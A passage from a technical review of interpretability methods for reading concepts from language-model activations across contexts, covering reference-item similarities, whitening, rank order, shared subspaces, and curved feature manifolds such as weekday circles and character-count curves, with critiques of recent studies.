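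r(x) = ( sim(h(x), h(a₁)), …, sim(h(x), h(aₘ)) ).

They use the cosine as the similarity, so 300 reference items turn an activation of any size into 300 numbers between −1 and 1.

Rotating all the activations doesn't change these numbers. For an orthogonal matrix Q and activations h and a written as rows,

(hQ)·(aQ) = hQQᵀaᵀ = haᵀ = h·a,

because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Setting a = h shows that lengths stay the same too, so the cosine does as well. The argument also covers reflections. Multiplying all activations by a positive number c multiplies the dot product by c² and the product of the two lengths by c², which cancel.

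A shift does change the cosine. Adding b to both activations gives

(h + b)·(a + b) = h·a + (h + a)·b + ‖b‖²,

and if b is large, the last term dominates. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but after adding (10, 10) to both it is 0.995. Subtracting the average activation in each context solves this, because the average shifts by b too. Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation inside many networks to keep activations centred. That is not a safe assumption for language models, since RMSNorm does not subtract a mean and David and Fomin found large shifts between contexts.

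The method was developed because separately trained networks often learn similar arrangements of the same items in incompatible coordinates. Moschella and colleagues tested it on two published sets of word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, using about 20,000 shared words and 300 random words as references. The conversion raised the average cosine between a word's two vectors from 0.01 to 0.86. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself, but only about half of its ten nearest neighbours were the same in both sets.

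They also trained a classifier on similarities from one network and applied it to similarities from another, with no further training. A classifier trained on English product reviews scored 90 on English reviews, measured by F1 (an accuracy measure that accounts for both false alarms and misses). With translated reviews as reference items, it scored 83 on Spanish and 66 on Japanese, using similarities from networks trained on those languages. With raw activations, the scores were 44 and 49, about as good as guessing.

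Networks can differ by more than a rotation, a shift and a change of scale. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, classifiers scored 73 to 82 on similarities from the network they were trained with, but only 31 to 62 on similarities from a different network. Similarities to reference items therefore match across networks only to the extent that the angles between items match, which the sequence of fits described earlier can test.

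### What contexts within one network require

A photograph used as a reference item shows the same thing whichever network processes it. But reference items may not stay fixed across contexts within one network, because a new context may change how the network represents them as well as the items being compared with them. Moschella and colleagues did not test this case, so the evidence above doesn't show that the method works across contexts.

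The researcher has to record the reference items again in every context. Comparing items from context C with reference activations saved from context A doesn't help, because h·a with a fixed a is a reading along a fixed axis, and it reverses in C like any other. For a long conversation, the researcher has to run the network on the conversation followed by each reference item separately, so that no reference item becomes part of the context for the next. This takes little compute in an experiment but could take a lot for a monitor that has to repeat it at every turn.

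At least one reference item must also have a known meaning. In the four-item example, distances alone can't show which end is "large", because they would be the same if the sizes were 4, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we know which item is the smallest, we can order the others by their distances from it, which are 1, 2 and 3 in all three contexts. The reference item should be at one end of the range. Distances from the item of size 2 can't distinguish size 1 from size 3, because both are 1 away.

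Two trusted reference items avoid this problem and also provide a unit. Let r be the activation of the item of size 1 in the current context and R that of the item of size 4. Then

t = (h − r)·(R − r) / ‖R − r‖²

is 0 at r and 1 at R, and 1 + 3t gives the correct size for every item in A, B and C. The value of t stays the same under any shift, rotation, reflection or uniform rescaling that affects all the activations.

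In the formula, R − r is a direction, so this method fits a new axis in each context from two labelled examples. Replacing r and R with averages over many small and many large reference items reduces the noise and makes the direction a difference of means. The advantage over refitting a probe is that the same few labels work in every context, as long as they remain correct.

Establishing whether the readings remain correct is the hardest part. Suppose the reference items stay at (1, 0, 0) and (4, 0, 0) but an item of size 3 moves to (−3, 0, 0). The reading is then −3, which is correct because the network now places this item at the other end of the axis. If the reference items had reversed along with the item, the reading would be 3, the same as before. That would be correct if the axis had turned, but not if the network now represented all three items differently.

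The reference items therefore determine which changes the reading can detect. In the chakra conversation that Lampinen and colleagues replayed, comparing statements about chakras with general facts would show that the chakra statements had switched sides, but comparing them with other statements about chakras could hide the switch.

Comparing the reference items with each other can catch some failures. If one has moved and the others have not, its distances to the others will differ between contexts. If all of them reverse together, these distances stay the same, so detecting the reversal requires evidence from outside the activations, such as whether the model still answers questions about the reference items correctly. Gemma still answered general questions well in the two long conversations, which supports using general facts as reference items there. They would be a poor choice under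 the opposite-day instruction.

### Learned reference items and whitening

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, a May preprint, change both the reference items and the similarity measure. Random reference items may be redundant or leave part of the space uncovered. Svendsen and colleagues replace them with weighted averages of real items,

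A = PX,

where each row of X is the activation of one item and each row of P contains non-negative weights that sum to 1. The same P applies in every network, so each average combines the same items everywhere. Training chooses the weights to spread the averages over the data and keep them from being too alike. An optional extra objective makes the same item's similarities agree across networks.

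Averages could also help when comparing contexts. If K items are about equally far from the mean in the same direction and a fraction f of them reverse, their average offset from the mean is multiplied by 1 − 2f, so it keeps its sign as long as fewer than half reverse. The optional objective is riskier because it favors reference items that make each item look the same in every context. Anyone who uses it for contexts should train only on control items that are not expected to change with context. Otherwise, the learned reference items may hide the changes of interest.

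In place of the cosine, Svendsen and colleagues use the *whitened inner product*,

s(h, a) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ),

with activations written as columns. Here μ is the mean and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in one network or, for our purposes, one context. Suppose a new context applies any invertible matrix M and any shift b, so that h becomes Mh + b. Then μ becomes Mμ + b and Σ becomes MΣMᵀ, and

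(M(h − μ))ᵀ (MΣMᵀ)⁻¹ M(a − μ) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ).

The similarity is therefore unchanged by stretches as well as by rotations and shifts. It also reflects how far an item is from the mean, which the cosine discards. In the four-item example, centred cosines with the item of size 4 are −1, −1, 1 and 1, so they only show which side of the mean an item is on. Whitened inner products with the same item are −1.8, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.8 in all three contexts. Σ has no inverse here, so these values use only the variance along the line on which the items lie.

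The results are much better than with random reference items and cosines. With classifiers trained on networks for other languages, the F1 score on French reviews rose from 67–69 to about 92, and on English reviews from 72–76 to about 88. Classifiers that used the raw activations of the French and English networks scored 94 and 90. The main comparison changes the reference items and the similarity measure together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes, and it is between networks rather than contexts.

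Whitening needs a lot of data from each context. With fewer activations than dimensions, it typically makes every pair of different activations in the sample equally similar, whatever they represent, much as it produced the spurious right angles in the hierarchy experiments. Collecting many more activations than dimensions avoids this, as does projecting onto a few principal components first or adding a constant to the variances before inverting them, though the constant makes the invariance only approximate. Whitening also removes real differences in spread, so the readings would be the same whether the network represents all sizes as nearly equal in a context or separates them widely.

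### Reading only the order

If a context stretches the gaps between items unevenly, even whitened similarities change, but the order may survive. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well it does. Rank the n items by their readings in each context, let dᵢ be the difference between item i's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)),

assuming no ties. The result is 1 for the same order and −1 for a complete reversal. In the four-item example, the readings on the first coordinate reverse between A and C, so the rank differences are 3, 1, 1 and 3 (ignoring sign), their squares sum to 20, and ρ = 1 − 120/60 = −1. In B, all four readings on that coordinate are 10, so there is no order and ρ is undefined.

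Rank order discards the zero, the unit and the size of the gaps, so readings of 1, 2, 3 and 400 count the same as 1, 2, 3 and 4. Order alone is enough for a monitor that sends the ten most suspicious answers to a human reviewer, but not for one that must flag everything above a threshold.

A high rank correlation can hide local reversals. Suppose 50 items fall into ten groups of five, and a new context reverses the order within every group but keeps the groups in order. The squared rank differences are 16, 4, 0, 4 and 16 in each group, or 400 across all ten groups, so ρ is still 0.98. Computing the correlation within each group as well would reveal these reversals, which matter when comparing similar items.

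Emotions are one example of a stable order, though across layers instead of contexts. In the preprint *Emotions Where Art Thou*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) used neutral sentences that a model had rewritten to express different emotions. At each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the principal components, and ranked the emotions by their average position along each component. In the base Llama 3.1 8B model, the average Spearman correlation between layers was 0.87, 0.83 and 0.80 for the first three components.

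They also report Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. The values of 0.82, 0.77 and 0.74 mean that on average 9%, 12% and 13% of emotion pairs switched order between layers. The other four models had Spearman correlations from 0.69 to 0.94 on the same sentences.

These results compare layers while each sentence's context stays the same, so they don't show whether a conversation could reorder the emotions. They also couldn't have revealed a reversal between layers, because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and Reichman and colleagues flipped signs where necessary to make the layers agree. To compare contexts, a researcher would fit the component in one context and apply it unchanged in the other, so that a complete reversal gives a rank correlation of −1.

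Reichman and colleagues come closest to varying the context when they compare the rewritten sentences with eight human-written datasets in five languages. The average cosine between an emotion's direction in the two kinds of text was 0.83 to 0.94, depending on the model and language. Distances were less stable, and in the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 they were severely distorted in about half the layers. Rank order might still hold where distances are distorted, but Reichman and colleagues did not report rank correlations between datasets.

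### Where networks keep an order and where they lose it

*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026), a preprint, gives a theoretical reason to expect ordered items to lie along a line. It considers a network that learns only which of two neighbouring items in a hidden order comes first. Suppose the network gives item i, represented by the vector hᵢ, a score sᵢ = w·hᵢ. Suppose also that each score must exceed the previous one by at least γ, and that training favours short vectors. Any part of hᵢ perpendicular to w adds length without changing the score, so the shortest solution has none. All the items then lie on one line, in order, with scores exactly γ apart.

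Small transformers that Singh trained in this way came close. With 15 items, position along the first principal component correlated at 0.96 with true rank at the point in training when the network was most accurate on unseen pairs. Both the line and the accuracy later deteriorated. The two end items were also further from their neighbours than the other items were from theirs. Singh attributes this to the end items having only one neighbour each, but the shortest solution under the stated constraints has equal gaps everywhere, so the stretching needs another explanation. The stretching is also a reason not to interpret the gaps between readings, even when the order is right.

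The theory gives each ordering its own w and no reason to expect two orderings to share one. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Singh fitted separate directions for the digits, the months and a list of size adjectives, and the cosines between them were below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer. This is weak evidence for separate axes, because each direction was fitted to about a dozen words or fewer, and two noisy directions would be nearly perpendicular anyway. In some middle layers, the digit direction predicted held-out digits worse than guessing the average. Still, neither the theory nor these results suggest a general "more than" axis that a user could apply to any ordered concept.

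In the July 2026 workshop paper *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar examined bracket depth, indentation, table position and the magnitude of numbers in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 4B. They averaged the activations for each value, such as each level of indentation, and passed the averages through an attention head's query weights. They then computed the absolute Spearman correlation between the first principal component of the result and the true order.

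In Qwen, the heads that rearranged the averages most kept the order of indentation levels fairly well, with correlations of at least 0.77, but for numbers the correlations were at most 0.23. These are again absolute values, so a complete reversal would count as perfect order. The indentation result is weaker evidence than it looks because there are only six levels, and a random order of six values would score at least 0.77 about 10% of the time. Several heads scored this high, but they all read the same averages, so they are not independent tests.

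The order of the numbers is still partly readable from the activations along a fitted direction, though not along the direction of greatest variance. Linear probes fitted to the same numbers had an R² of 0.54 to 0.69 on held-out examples. A single dominant component also need not represent order. For bracket depth, one component explained over 90% of the variance between averages, but in Gemma 2 2B, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical averages and only depth 0 differed clearly, so the component may mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets".

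Bassi and Tomar also replaced each activation's position along the top three components with the position of an activation for a different value. Probe accuracy fell at least 28 times as much as when they did the same along three random directions. This confirms that the components contain the information the probes use, but not that the model uses it, because they did not measure how the replacement affected the model's output.

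### A change of task can reorder preferences

None of these studies compares how the same items are ordered in different contexts. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) does, but it measures models' choices, not their activations. The researchers asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. A neutral version had no writing task.

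In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on traits such as having "better vibes" or being more democratic. Their choices differed significantly between tasks in 37% of 300 cases, where each case was one combination of model, trait and pair of tasks. Llama 3.3 70B's choices also differed significantly between tasks in 37% of its cases. Rewording the prompt changed its choices significantly in 10% of cases, and changing the randomness of the output did so in 5%, the rate expected by chance.

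In another, they compared 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, saving animals or preventing deaths in different regions, and estimated a utility for each outcome in each context. The average Spearman correlation between contexts was 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation was lower within some categories. For outcomes about human life, it averaged 0.88 over all pairs of contexts and 0.71 over each model's least similar pair. In Qwen3 30B, the correlation for that pair was 0.42. The overall order is stable mostly because the differences between categories are large, as in the example with ten groups.

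The ratios between utilities were even less stable. For the typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. These ratios depend on a reference item, because choices between pairs determine utilities only up to an added constant. Trhlik and colleagues fixed the outcome "no change" at zero in every context. If a context changes how a model values "no change", every ratio changes. For example, utilities of 3 and 1 have a ratio of 3, but if the reference item rises by 0.5, they become 2.5 and 0.5, with a ratio of 5. The figure of 2.47 therefore combines changes in how the model values the outcomes with any change in how it values the reference item. The ranks don't depend on which outcome is set to zero.

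These results show that the order a researcher wants to read may depend on the task. If it does, an internal reading that stayed constant across tasks would fail to predict what the model chooses. Because the results concern behaviour, they can't show whether an internal axis moved, the items moved along it, or the model turned the same activations into a different choice.

### Facts that models find by their order of mention

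Sometimes a direction that seems to reverse has only been mislabeled. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, gives a clear example. Here "order" means the sequence in which a prompt states its facts, not a ranking of items by some quantity.

Zhou gave models short lists such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear." and asked what one of the people eats. For each list, Zhou recorded the activation at the last position of the prompt, once for the question about Alice and once for the question about Bob, and subtracted the first from the second. The proposed explanation is that

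h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + error,

where c_C depends only on the list C, and a_p depends only on the position p in the list of the fact that question q asks about. The difference between the two questions is then a₂ − a₁ for any names and foods. If the list mentions Bob first, the same two questions give −(a₂ − a₁).

Both predictions held in the three main models, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. With new names, the average cosine with the original direction was 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92. With the facts in the opposite order, it was −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. The cosines had the same signs in eleven other models, although the weakest reversal was −0.44.

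The label "second fact rather than first" fits this direction in every list, but under the label "Bob rather than Alice" the direction reverses whenever the two sentences swap places. Similarly, the Othello network had a stable direction for "mine" and "yours" but not for black and white. A direction that reverses may therefore consistently track something else, such as a position or a role, which is worth checking before replacing the axis.

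In ordinary lists, the second fact also contains the second name. To separate the fact's position from the name's, Zhou used lists such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Here Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In 96 to 99% of cases, activations for questions about these lists were closer to the typical activation for the fact's position than to the typical activation for the name's position.

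To test whether models use this information, Zhou averaged the difference in activations between two positions over many lists and added the resulting vector to the activation for a question about a new list. If the vector runs from the first position to the second, the model should answer with the second fact, even though the question still names the person in the first. The lists had four facts because with only two, any disturbance that changed the answer would produce the predicted one.

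In another test, Zhou replaced the whole activation with one from a different list. If the activation represents a position, the model should answer with the fact at that position in its own list, not with the food from the other list. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the intended fact:

| Change to the activation at the last position | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
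|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector between two positions | 84.1 | 53.9 | 36.2 |
| Add a random vector of equal length | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Use the model's own activation for the intended question | 96.9 | 96.4 | 91.9 |
| Use an activation from another list, for the intended position | 80.9 | 72.0 | 51.3 |
| Use an activation from another list, for the original position | 1.7 | 13.9 | 6.1 |

The third row shows the best result one could expect from changing a single activation. Compared with that, the added vector is very effective in Qwen and much less effective in Llama. Vectors computed from the questions without the facts never produced the intended answer, and vectors computed from a bare list of the names did so in at most 3.9% of cases. The model therefore needs both the question and the facts in its input to form this direction.

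As a further test, Zhou estimated vectors on lists in one order and applied them to lists with the same kinds of fact in a different order. The vectors were used to change the person in question. In Qwen, vectors chosen for the original pair of questions gave the intended answer in 9.0% of cases, while vectors chosen for the facts' new positions did so in 69.7%. The corresponding figures were 17.6% and 40.8% in Gemma, and 6.2% and 15.7% in Llama.

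This is stronger causal evidence than the other studies of order provide, but it is recent, and nobody has reported an independent replication. Most of the prompts were simple lists. In short paragraphs with unrelated sentences between the facts, the success rate fell to 44.5% in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama. Success also depends heavily on the layer. In one set of prompts, the vector worked in 44.3% of cases at block 22 of Gemma and in none at block 23, where replacing the activation with the model's own activation for the intended question still worked in 96%. Closer to the output, the activation increasingly represents the answer instead of the position of the fact.

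In lists of four facts, the typical activations for the four positions form a tetrahedron, so distinguishing all of them takes three directions. Order of mention is therefore not a single axis on which later facts have higher readings. In longer lists, neighbouring positions get closer together towards the end, and the added vector reaches the first fact most reliably.

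## Using a subspace or a curved surface instead of one axis

The direction that represents a concept may change between contexts but stay within a few dimensions. In the four-item example, size increases along (1, 0, 0) in context A, (0, 1, 0) in B and (−1, 0, 0) in C. No single axis represents size in all three contexts, but the plane of the first two coordinates contains all three directions. That plane is a *subspace*, meaning the set of all combinations of a few directions.

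### Finding a subspace that contexts share

To look for a shared subspace in a real network:

1. Fit the concept's direction in each of many contexts, using the same method and equally many examples. Scale each direction to length 1 and stack them as the rows of a matrix D.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition D = UΣVᵀ. The first r columns of V, written Vᵣ, span the r-dimensional subspace that captures as much as possible of the directions' total squared length.
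3. Choose r using contexts that did not contribute to D.
4. Repeat with a different set of contexts and compare the two subspaces.

In the example, the squared singular values are 2, 1 and 0, so one dimension captures two thirds of the squared length and two capture all of it. The reversal in C needs no extra dimension, because a direction and its opposite lie on the same line. Principal component analysis is a poor substitute for the second step because it subtracts the average direction, which is what the contexts have in common.

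One way to choose r is to leave out one context at a time and compute ‖Vᵣᵀw‖², the share of the held-out direction w that falls inside the subspace. This share never falls as r grows, and it reaches 1 when r equals the full dimension d, so it needs a floor and a ceiling. The floor is r/d, the average share for a random direction. The ceiling is below 1 because w is a noisy estimate, and most of its noise lies outside even the right subspace. Under the noise model used earlier for cosines, the ceiling is roughly the cosine between two independent fits of the same size in that context. If that cosine is 0.8 and the share levels off near 0.8 at r = 3, more dimensions are unlikely to help. You can also fit a probe in the held-out context using only the r coordinates and test it on new items. Unlike the share, the probe's accuracy can fall when extra dimensions add only noise.

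In the example, leaving out B gives a share of 0 because A and C supply only the first coordinate. Three contexts are therefore too few to conclude that size would also lie in the plane in a fourth context.

Comparing subspaces is harder than comparing directions because one plane has many bases. Both (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), (−1, 0, 0) are bases of the same plane, yet comparing them vector by vector gives cosines of 0. *Principal angles* don't depend on the choice of basis. The first, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The next, θ₂, is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair that gave θ₁, and so on. If the columns of a matrix P are perpendicular unit vectors that form a basis of one subspace, and the columns of Q do the same for the other, the singular values of PᵀQ are cos θ₁, cos θ₂ and so on.

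For example, let P have columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and let Q have columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.6). Then PᵀQ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.8), so the principal angles are 0 and about 37 degrees. The planes share a line, and one is tilted around it. If the model represents size along the shared line in a new context, the old plane, spanned by P's columns, still captures the whole direction. If the model instead represents size along (0, 0.8, 0.6), the old plane captures only 64% of the direction's squared length.

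A small first principal angle can be meaningless. Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share a line, so their first angle is always zero. For random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles average r/d. That is 0.67 for planes in three dimensions, compared with 0.82 in the example, and 0.0015 for six-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space. Noise also increases principal angles, so comparing subspaces between contexts requires the same split-half baseline as a cosine.

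### What a stable subspace leaves open

Knowing the subspace narrows down which coordinates to check, but it doesn't determine how to interpret their values. In the example, the first two coordinates hold size in every context, but a reader must know the context to choose the right coordinate and sign. The activation (10, 3, 0) represents an item of size 3 in context B, but someone who thought it came from context A would read its size as 10.

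The location of an activation sometimes reveals the context, as the 10 does here, but not always. Suppose a fourth context represents size s as (5 − s, 0, 0). It uses the same four points as A in the opposite order. Because (1, 0, 0) represents size 1 in A and size 4 in the new context, no rule, linear or otherwise, can recover the size from the activation alone.

The main practical benefit is that refitting for a new context takes fewer labelled examples. A linear probe within a plane has two weights and an offset, so a few examples may be enough, whereas a probe on the full activation has thousands of weights. The researcher still needs those labels, or a map from another context's coordinates.

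### Circles of days and months

Some concepts need several dimensions even within one context. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) studies weekdays and months. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a unit circle, an axis from the center through Monday gives Monday a value of 1 and both Tuesday and Sunday a value of 0.62. A second axis separates Tuesday from Sunday, and the angle calculated from both axes identifies the day.

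Two coordinates could also be two separate one-dimensional features that happen to appear in the same plot. Engels and colleagues therefore call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts. For the weekday plane in GPT-2, no rotation reduced the mutual information between the two coordinates below 0.95 bits, so they were far from independent. These tests measure degrees of statistical reducibility, so they can't show whether the model uses the plane as a unit.

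Engels and colleagues looked for such planes by grouping sparse autoencoder features with similar directions, reconstructing the activations from each group alone, and examining the principal components. In GPT-2 this produced circles for weekdays and months and an arc for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, these three ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on a combined score for irreducibility. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

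They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144. To find the circle, Engels and colleagues took the first five principal components z of the activation at the day's name and fitted a matrix P that minimises

Σ‖Pz − (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))‖²,

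where k is the number of the day. They replaced the circular part of the activation with the point for a different day and set everything else to its average over the prompts. In early layers, this moved the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

Intervening on the circle also usually worked better than replacing all five principal components. The comparison was biased towards the circle, because the five-component replacement left the rest of the activation intact, including any other traces of the original day. The intervention was necessary because a model can have a weekday circle and still do the task poorly. GPT-2 has one but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly.

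How one finds the plane affects how widely it works. A circle fitted at layer 8 of Mistral had almost no effect at layer 6, where the average difference in log-odds between the original and new answers was 0.03 (more negative is better). The plane from the sparse autoencoder at layer 8 gave −2.32 at layer 6, although it did slightly worse than the fitted circle at layer 8. These results are evidence about transfer between layers, not between contexts. A prompt can also replace the circle's order, as David and Fomin found with scrambled weeks, so a plane fitted on ordinary calendar questions needs the frozen test too.

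### A curve that counts characters

The Jacobian lens showed no numbers while a Claude model wrapped text to a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) had already examined how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does this task. The model has to track the number of characters in the current line, compare it with the line width, and decide whether the next word will fit.

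Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components were needed to capture 95% of their variance. Ten sparse features cover the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Researchers would normally take that as strong evidence for an axis, but the probe misses most of the curve's geometry.

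Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise. A single axis leaves too little room to tell 150 values apart, while 150 perpendicular directions would use too much of the activation space. A curve that bends through a few dimensions keeps nearby counts similar and separates the others. It also lets an attention head compare the current count with the line width. The head rotates the count curve to line up with the width curve at a chosen offset, so the dot product is large when the line is nearly full.

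Because of this bending, the cosine similarity to the average activation for a given count falls below zero and then rises again as the count moves away from that value. Ranking counts by their similarity to one reference count would therefore put some distant counts ahead of closer ones.

Removing the subspace from an early layer substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average for the true count with the average for another count, within the six dimensions alone, changed where the model broke the line. Both results support a causal role for the subspace. However, the six dimensions were chosen using the variance of the averages, not held-out contexts, and some of the features split according to line width. Using the curve on other kinds of text would require refitting it with whole line widths and document types left out. Anthropic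 published this study, too, on its own research site.

### Local probes and steering along a curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, a February 2026 preprint from the interpretability company Goodfire, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues studied quantities determined by the context. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The activations for different means formed a curve, as did the activations for different standard deviations. Other Llama, OLMo and LFM models showed similar curves.

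To read the mean, they fitted a *linear field probe*, a family of probes that each cover one region of the curve. It had one weight vector for each of nine means from 300 to 700, and it predicted the mean whose vector had the highest dot product with the activation. On held-out activations, it was right 87% of the time at the lowest layer and 99% at the highest. Neighbouring weight vectors pointed in similar directions, and a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked only on nearby pairs of means.

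Sarfati and colleagues take the failure on distant pairs as evidence of curvature, but a probe could also fail this way on a straight line. A probe with its boundary at 325 puts both 400 and 450 on the upper side, so it classifies that pair no better than chance even if its direction is still perfect. AUROC would avoid this problem because it needs no boundary.

The changing probe directions aren't conclusive evidence of a curve either, because the probes had no offset. For example, three classes at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (3, 1) lie on a straight line, but the weight vectors (1, −0.5), (2, −2) and (3, −4.5), which classify them correctly without offsets, point in different directions. The constant second coordinate acts as the offset. The plotted averages are more direct evidence.

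Following the curve matters for steering. One way to move the model's predicted mean from 300 to 500 is to add half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This straight step cuts across the curve, and it raised the predicted mean as intended but also made the predicted spread much larger. When Sarfati and colleagues instead moved the activation along a smooth curve through the averages for intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

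The curved method had more information because its path apparently passed through the average activation for 500, which was the target. A stricter comparison would fit the path without the target. The wider spread may also be a natural state for the model, since the model's own prediction became more spread out before settling when the numbers in a prompt switched from a mean of 300 to 700. It is still an unwanted side effect for anyone who meant to change only the mean. A version of curved steering built from the probe weights kept the spread steady only between 300 and 500.

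One negative result bears directly on context. Sarfati and colleagues tried to predict the activation for any combination of mean and spread by adding two separate effects:

h(μ, σ) ≈ h(500, 100) + u(μ) + v(σ).

The predictions did not match the real averages, so the way the activation changes with the mean depends on the spread. A curve fitted at one spread can't simply be shifted to another. All of this concerns numbers, where the true parameters are known, but most concepts in ordinary text have no such scale to draw a curve against.

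### Choosing among shapes

Plots of principal components invite a researcher to see whatever shape seems natural. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, a peer-reviewed journal article, make the choice explicit. The researcher first states how far apart two labels should be under each candidate shape. For dates on a circle, with the year scaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance is

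d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|)),

which places 31 December next to 1 January. For a straight line it is |yᵢ − yⱼ|, and for clusters it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories. The method then fits a linear map W to three dimensions so that distances between the mapped activations match these targets. The score is the error on held-out items,

S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ²,

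summed over pairs, and the shape with the lowest error wins.

Tiblias and colleagues gave eight models short texts stating three people's birthdays, followed by different questions. When the question depended on the order of the dates, a circle fitted the activations at the end of the prompt best in seven models, and a close variant of a circle fitted best in the eighth. Clusters fitted best in all eight models when the question asked who was born in a particular season, but in only four when it asked about warm or cold months. They conclude that models reshape their representations of the same dates to suit the question.

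The evidence for reshaping is weaker than the change in the best-fitting shape suggests. The season fits evidently used the four seasons as labels, since hundreds of dates can't all be equally far apart in three dimensions. As with the seven weekdays, a linear map can usually send four category averages to any arrangement, including the corners of a tetrahedron or points on a circle, so the errors are weak evidence about the original shape. A more direct test would fit the circle of dates to the activations under both questions and compare the errors.

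Scores for different shapes were often close, so Tiblias and colleagues used repeated cross-validation and then 500 bootstrap samples to break ties. Resampling can show that a small difference is consistent within a dataset, but the difference is still small. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that a model may hold several valid shapes at once. The method also can't discover a shape that nobody proposed.

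### Searching for subspaces without labels

The peer-reviewed conference paper *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces without naming any concept first. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation, rotates the space to bring each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every subspace. Suppose an activation stores two independent variables, each with ten possible values. A subspace that holds one variable contains ten clumps of points, so every point has a close neighbour. If a subspace mixes both variables, it contains up to a hundred combinations, and neighbours are further apart. The method starts with small subspaces and merges pairs that still share a lot of information.

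Earlier research had identified where GPT-2 Small stores particular facts, such as the previous word, during certain tasks. Huang and Hahn patched each subspace in turn and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few of them. A score of 0 means that all subspaces have equal effects, and a score near 1 means that one subspace has nearly all of the effect. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for groups of sparse autoencoder features, 0.38 for principal components and 0.21 for a random division. They chose the method's settings using results from these same tests, so 0.71 is probably optimistic.

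They also tried to separate what a model reads in its prompt from what it learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then asks the model to complete the same claim. Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Huang and Hahn made two altered versions:

- With an invented name in both places, the model has no stored knowledge to use.
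- With an invented name in the first place only, the prompt no longer says anything about Planck.

Patching one 256-dimensional subspace from the version without stored knowledge raised the share of answers taken from the prompt to 100%. Patching the same subspace from the other version didn't change the rate of stored answers, so the subspace appears to carry stored knowledge but not the prompt's claim. Patching a different, 64-dimensional subspace affected only the use of the prompt. The two effects were similarly separate in Gemma 2 2B, but in the baseline divisions the two kinds of patch usually affected the same subspaces.

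This division is useful, but 256 dimensions are a sixth of Qwen's activation space, and patching a subspace can produce misleading effects of its own, discussed in the section on interventions. Huang and Hahn report that most of the subspaces they inspected held the same kind of information across inputs, but that a subspace's meaning can vary with the pattern in the text or the mechanism it triggers.

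### Controls for having too many dimensions

Adding dimensions makes it easier to find almost any signal. With k coordinates and an offset, a linear probe can fit any two-class labelling of k + 1 points in general position, including a random one. A random subspace with a few hundred dimensions roughly preserves the distances between activations, so a probe may work there even though the subspace has nothing to do with the concept.

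The shuffled-label baseline suggested earlier for cosines also works for subspaces, provided that the researcher repeats every choice, such as the layer, rank and shape, with the shuffled labels. For lengths of time, Tiblias and colleagues report a held-out error of 0.60 to 0.63 with randomised labels and 0.07 to 0.11 with the real ones, so the method's flexibility alone does not explain the fit.

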